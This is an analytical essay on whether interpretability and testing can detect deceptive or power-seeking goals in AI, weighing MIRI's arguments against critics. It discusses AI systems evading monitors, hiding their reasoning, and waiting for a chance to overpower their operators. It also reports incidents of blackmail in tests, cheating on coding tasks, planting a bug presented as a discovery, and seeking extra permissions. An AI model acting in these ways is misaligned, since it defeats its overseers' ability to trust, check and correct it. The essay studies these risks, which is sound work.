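### The steps after opacity

The book's eleventh chapter, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, is about how AI companies approach alignment, the problem of getting extremely capable AIs to steer in an intended direction. MIRI's case that they will fail needs these claims as well as the claim that networks are grown:

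1. Current training methods tend to produce goals that differ from the ones developers wanted.
2. Tests cover only some of the conditions a system will meet, and developers can't make up for this by checking its goals from the inside.
3. A much more capable system will meet new conditions, above all a real chance to overpower the people who run it.
4. A failure in those conditions may be irreversible.
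5. Being able to read a bad thought doesn't give anyone the means to replace it with a good one.

Only the claim about checking goals from the inside depends directly on the state of interpretability. Yudkowsky and Soares say they expected alignment to be difficult even when it seemed that people would work out how intelligence functions in the course of building it. Better interpretability could therefore weaken their case considerably without, in their view, refuting it.

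They still want more interpretability research. They told the foundation they advised that this research would be easier for outsiders to scale up than MIRI's own work, and easier for a grantmaker to judge. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they call understanding what AIs are thinking enormously helpful for alignment research, but not a full solution.

### Tests before the point of no return

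Tests are most informative when they resemble what comes later. Suppose a developer samples a million conversations at random from the kind a model will have with the public, and none goes seriously wrong. The failure rate p could still be as high as the value that would produce such a clean run one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.05

This gives a p of about 3 in a million, so the model could still fail about 3,000 times in a billion conversations. Developers can accept that if they can find and correct the failures, but not if a single failure would prevent any further correction. The bound also holds only for conversations like those in the sample, so it doesn't limit how often the model could fail in situations that none of them contained.

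In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't test an AI in the situation that matters, when it could succeed in turning on its operators. They can only test it earlier, while such an attempt would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to trying out your colleague Bob as mock dictator of your town before making him dictator of your country. You would learn little, because the townspeople could still beat him up. Tricking a weak AI into thinking it could take over would also teach developers little, they argue, because an AI dumb enough to fall for the trick isn't the one that will see a real opportunity.

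They accept that engineers occasionally get something right on the first try when they have robust tools and strong theories. A mature theory of cognition might let researchers predict from laboratory results what an AI would do with real power. But nobody could have tested that theory on an AI with real power either. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions in many domains, but a delivery to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have failed if planned with it. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

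The Newton analogy is the best argument for taking even a small unexplained remainder seriously, since Mercury's drift was a tiny part of what Newton's theory had to explain. But the analogy was chosen with hindsight. Many small anomalies turn out to be measurement errors, and nobody could have known in advance whether Mercury's drift was one of them.

Critics mostly dispute that there is a sharp line between before and after. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that Microsoft can't be shut down as easily as a simple tool, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle ground, where people can observe problems and correct them, as engineers did with cars and planes. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI patched each problem as it appeared, without discovering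 a general solution to alignment. All three have a stake in the answer because they co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

Kraus has the same objection. He doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a clean break, unless they assume that machine intelligence will jump at some threshold, as human intelligence jumped past that of chimpanzees. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* adds that the book dwells on accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely.

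Yudkowsky and Soares have replied to the point about gradual progress by comparing AIs to dragons. They argue that if you tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly they grew, because the adults would one day join together and kill you. Barnett and his co-authors answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

Slow growth helps because each new system differs less from the last one that people tested. A system of middling power would also have real opportunities to misbehave when the stakes are modest, for example by stealing from a company, which makes it a better test than Bob's town. But a system that can distinguish modest stakes from high ones, and has a reason to wait, would look from the outside just like a system with good goals.

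### Looking for the goals inside

Amodei agrees with MIRI about the limits of outside tests. He compares questioning a model about deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. How they answer may reveal something, but the method is obviously unreliable. Reading the model's internals looks more promising, because a model skilled at deception can say whatever its examiners want to hear, but disguising its own computations seems much harder.

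Nanda used to believe that this made interpretability a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks the argument applies a strict standard to outside tests and a lax one to interpretability, which has deep problems, including superposition and the error in its best tools. He loosely defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect either approach to reach that against a superintelligence without a breakthrough. He isn't very confident in this forecast, partly because he can't predict what thousands of AI researchers in a data centre might discover.

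He nonetheless wants the safeguards to include interpretability, alongside methods that don't require examining a model's internals. Developers can have another model read the model's written reasoning, or edit that reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't in a test. They can also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. How much an internal monitor adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as these outside methods. Suppose the outside methods miss 20 per cent of deceptive acts and the internal monitor misses half. If their failures are unrelated, 10 per cent of deceptive acts get past both, but if the internal monitor misses everything that the outside methods miss, the figure stays at 20 per cent.

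Nanda is thinking mainly of systems short of superintelligence, which could be dangerous but would be easier to evaluate and control. He is nearly as gloomy as MIRI about superintelligence. He sees three options: don't build it, rely on earlier AIs to find better methods, or deploy it without fully reliable safeguards and "roll the dice".

MIRI doubts the plan of using AIs to monitor other AIs. On the supplement's page *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weak monitor will struggle to follow what brilliant human scientists can't, while a monitor clever enough to succeed may itself be dangerous. This is a good objection to relying on the monitor alone. It is weaker against a monitor with one narrow job, because a detector can work without understanding the whole process it monitors. For example, the probes that detected harmful requests in Gemma were far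 simpler than Gemma.

Amodei expects more from interpretability. He pictures it working like a medical scan, which a doctor uses to diagnose a disease and later to check whether a drug has worked. But by his own estimates, it may come too late. In April 2025, he estimated that interpretability would take five to ten years to mature, which means 2030 at the earliest, and that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He proposed export controls on chips to China, which might give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to advance interpretability, but even two years would be shorter than the gap of at least three years between his dates.

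Anthropic has little time left to meet its nearer target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Its 2026 J-lens paper does not report how often the method catches real problems. A tool could meet the target by finding common problems, which make up most of the total, and still miss the few that could do serious harm.

Others still aim for something close to full understanding. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends this aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and rejects claims that it is dead. He points to progress towards simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, including OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, and argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The quotation-mark circuit is a fair example, since anyone can check it connection by connection. But it is unclear whether the approach can ever work for a superintelligence,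 because sparse models need so much extra computation.

### Reading a thought and changing it

If a scan of a model's internals raises an alarm, Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to retrain the model until the alarm stops. They think this would mostly teach the model to hide its thoughts. In their view, training can't remove the temptation to subvert the operators, because a system whose preferences differ from its operators' really would get more of what it prefers by subverting them. A system good at noticing opportunities would notice this one too.

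How much a detector helps depends on whether developers scrap the models it flags or retrain them until it stops flagging them. Suppose 10 of 100 trained models would deceive their operators, and a detector catches 8 of the 10 with no false alarms. If the developers scrap those 8, then 2 of the remaining 92 are deceptive, about 2 per cent instead of 10. If they instead retrain the 8 until none is flagged, and this cures 4 and teaches the other 4 to evade the detector, then 6 of the 100 models are deceptive and the detector can't find any of them.

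The figure of one half is invented, and the true one might be far better or worse. But the example shows that MIRI's objection is partly a prediction about what companies will do. A company that used its detector only to reject models, and never to train them, would avoid much of the problem. But it would have to throw away very expensive models, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe anybody will do that.

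They also write that no engineer is close to understanding exactly which mechanisms cause models to make up answers, or to being able to remove them, and that deception would be harder still. Researchers have got somewhat further than this suggests. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features partly explained some made-up answers, though that is a long way from being able to prevent them.

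In other cases, researchers have used what they found inside a model to change its behavior directly. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and amplified it, which made the chatbot bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Barez and colleagues describe a more useful version for a medical chatbot that gives in when a patient who has fainted insists it is only stress. Researchers record the activations for pairs of statements, one standing by an assessment and one abandoning it to please the user, and average the differences to get a direction. Adding this direction to the residual stream as the model writes should make it stand by its assessment. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* even says that the best interpretability techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models.

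These successes show that reading a model's internals can help developers change it, but MIRI's claim is narrower than a flat denial of this. Directions like this often work worse on tasks that differ a little from the examples used to find them, and nothing alerts the developer when they stop working. Barez and colleagues also concede that developers can't learn what a model ought to value from understanding how it refuses requests. Making a chatbot give in less easily to users is a much smaller task than making a machine care about the right things in every situation it might face.

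Soares also worries that interpretability would probably make AI more powerful before anyone learns to aim it, which *quick takes on ai is easy to control* describes as a problem of ordering. He expects a detailed view of a network to reveal a mess of coincidences and hacks, and thinks that whoever can see the mess can tidy it up and make the system more capable. If he is right, the billion dollars that MIRI would like somebody to spend on interpretability would also speed up the technology MIRI wants to stop.

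### Shaping a network without reading it

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* that developers may not need to understand a network to give it good goals. Parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, with words, rewards and punishments, but developers can run controlled experiments on a network, and gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, including those that nobody understands. According to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the essay puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

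Barnett and his co-authors use a similar argument against the book's comparison with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares say that evolution selected people for having descendants but produced a species that loves ice cream, so training may likewise produce goals that designers never intended. Barnett and his co-authors reply that evolution could act only on genes, which contain none of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent acts on the network itself. They think upbringing is a better comparison. If you raise someone in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest, you can predict their view of it quite reliably.

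*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that evolution also had "white-box" access to human architecture, but this doesn't answer the point about genes. *Quick takes* replies that having the weights is very different from understanding them. That is true, but Belrose and Pope claim only that developers can shape a network they don't understand.

A better reply is that direct access to the weights gives developers fine control over whatever is active in training, but much less over the rest. In the example of "Paris" and "Rome", the gradient was proportional to the activation that the weight multiplied. If that activation is 0 on every training text, the gradient is always 0, and gradient descent never corrects the weight, even if developers have complete access to it.

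Belrose and Pope could answer that training is unlikely to build a mechanism that the network never uses during training, and that weight decay, where developers use it, would gradually remove such a mechanism. Both points are fair, and they make it seem unlikely that a fully formed plot would lie dormant through training. They are less reassuring about ordinary mechanisms, such as planning and modelling what people believe, which the network uses throughout training and which might combine in a new way when the system first has real power.

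### Whether anyone can test the book's case

Barnett and his co-authors' more basic complaint is that MIRI's theory makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about the systems people can study now. They ask for a theory with some evidence behind it, not for an example of an existing hostile superintelligence. The supplement's evidence that AIs have alien drives includes Claude models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks, a period when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that flattered users or fed their delusions. The critics reply that all of this behaviour is rare and recognisably human.

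This works as a reply to the word "alien", but readers who discussed the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that it gives little reassurance about safety. One pointed out that a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, because people's preferences differ and are often selfish. Another argued that some dangers can't appear until systems are capable enough, and that critics dismiss the demonstrations researchers do produce as toys.

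As evidence, the critics note that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They compare suspecting AIs of hidden motives to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office. But people already know a lot about their colleagues, including that they are human and that nobody spent months adjusting their brains until they seemed friendly. Since the essay appeared in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 has planted a bug in a test and presented it as a discovery, and Claude Mythos Preview has sometimes tried to gain extra permissions. These incidents are more serious than flattery, though neither amounts to a plot against humanity.

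Interpretability could provide some of the evidence that the critics want. If a model's friendliness is a performance, it should depend on the model believing that someone is watching. Anthropic's blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was a rough test of this. Removing the words for fiction and testing led to blackmail attempts, but only in a small share of runs. On a simple reading, a little of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test and much of it didn't, which doesn't fit a pure performance. The result comes from a single scenario and from a model that isn't superintelligent.

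### When 70 per cent is enough and 99 per cent isn't

How much a gap in understanding matters depends on what is in the gap. Suppose that a model can't deceive anyone without five mechanisms working together. One might track what the user believes, for example, and another hold back the true answer. All five are strongly active whenever the model deceives. Researchers have explained 70 per cent of the model's mechanisms, and each of the five has the same 70 per cent chance of being among them. The chance that all five are in the unexplained 30 per cent is:

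0.3⁵ = 0.0024

That is about 1 in 400, so the researchers would almost certainly recognise at least one part of any deception.

Now suppose instead that the danger lies in a single feature that is active on one token in ten million. If about 100 features are active on a typical token, all equally strong and in perpendicular directions, this feature's share of the variance is:

(1/10,000,000) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

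A dictionary that explains 99 per cent of the variance leaves 1 per cent unexplained, enough for ten million features as rare as this one. The second model scores far better than the first, but its dangerous feature could easily be missing from the dictionary.

Each case is slightly oversimplified. The dictionary might miss all five mechanisms together if they are active on a kind of prompt that it represents badly, such as the scrambled spelling that Haiku's transcoder failed on. The chance of missing them all would then be closer to 30 per cent than to 1 in 400. Recognising one mechanism might not help much either, because a model also withholds the truth when helping someone plan a surprise party.

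The rare feature may still be detectable when it matters. If it is strong when active, the reconstruction error should jump. Barez and colleagues mention monitors that learn what activations look like in normal use and flag anything unusual. Such a monitor could flag the feature even if nobody had labeled it, though it would also flag harmless oddities.

Neither percentage measures the danger that a new situation might combine familiar features in a way that no training text or test did. Researchers could then fail to predict what the model would do even if they had correctly labeled every feature in it.

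Some results suggest that safety-relevant mechanisms are strong and easy to find. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arditi and others, which reported that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. They also cite research on sleeper agents, which are models trained to hide bad behaviour from ordinary tests. Researchers could still detect the hidden behaviour from the models' activations. But developers train models heavily to refuse, and researchers planted the sleeper agents' behaviour, so both mechanisms may be more prominent than a fault that arose by accident.

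Researchers could get better evidence by planting faults that are triggered often, seldom or almost never, then giving auditors dictionaries of several sizes. If auditors found even the rarest faults with modest dictionaries, leaving 30 per cent unexplained would look much less worrying. If they kept missing those faults as the score rose from 70 to 99 per cent, the score would be almost useless as a measure of safety.

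For a fault that nobody planted, researchers could rerun the incident using only the rebuilt activations, without the error. If the model still misbehaves, the dictionary contains enough of the mechanism to produce the behaviour. If it stops, the missing part may have been essential, provided that removing an equal amount of explained activity doesn't also stop it. Researchers could also check how often the features involved are active on ordinary text. Over many incidents, this would give a rough picture of whether dangerous mechanisms tend to be common or rare, at least among the faults people noticed.

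All of this evidence would come from existing systems, so MIRI could still say that a superintelligence might be different. But that would be harder to believe if dangerous mechanisms were always common and easy to find across a long series of models. The opposite finding would make the reliable scan Amodei hopes for seem much less likely.

### The survey's verdict

Barez and colleagues write in their survey that many researchers assume understanding how models work makes models safer, an assumption they call "largely untested". They say the field has made real progress in extracting features, discovering circuits and changing behaviour, but that its usefulness for safety remains debated. One recent comparison they cite found no clear benefit from giving current mechanistic tools to AI agents that investigate other models.

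They consider false confidence the most insidious risk. In their example, a team reports that it found no circuit for deception, but its analysis covered only 30 per cent of the model's computations, and the circuit was in the other 70 per cent. They would have the team report instead that it found no such circuit among, say, the components with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, which is more accurate but would reassure a regulator much less.

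High coverage doesn't remove the risk. A dictionary or transcoder is a separate network that can reproduce a model's activations by computing them differently, so the model may contain a deceptive mechanism that the copy lacks. Explanations that look complete can also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues found both incomplete. These were small networks doing exact mathematics, and they had not learned to avoid detection. Barez and colleagues worry that sufficiently capable models might learn to do so, for example by spreading a computation over many components, and that better tools would then lead to better hiding.

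They don't draw MIRI's conclusion from this. They recommend using interpretability as one layer of defence among several, and warn that insisting on complete understanding before release could delay useful products and take money from safeguards that work sooner. They would generally let companies deploy AI services that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, except in special cases such as high-stakes domains. Few cases, if any, have higher stakes than a superintelligence, and nobody has yet defined a threshold for one.
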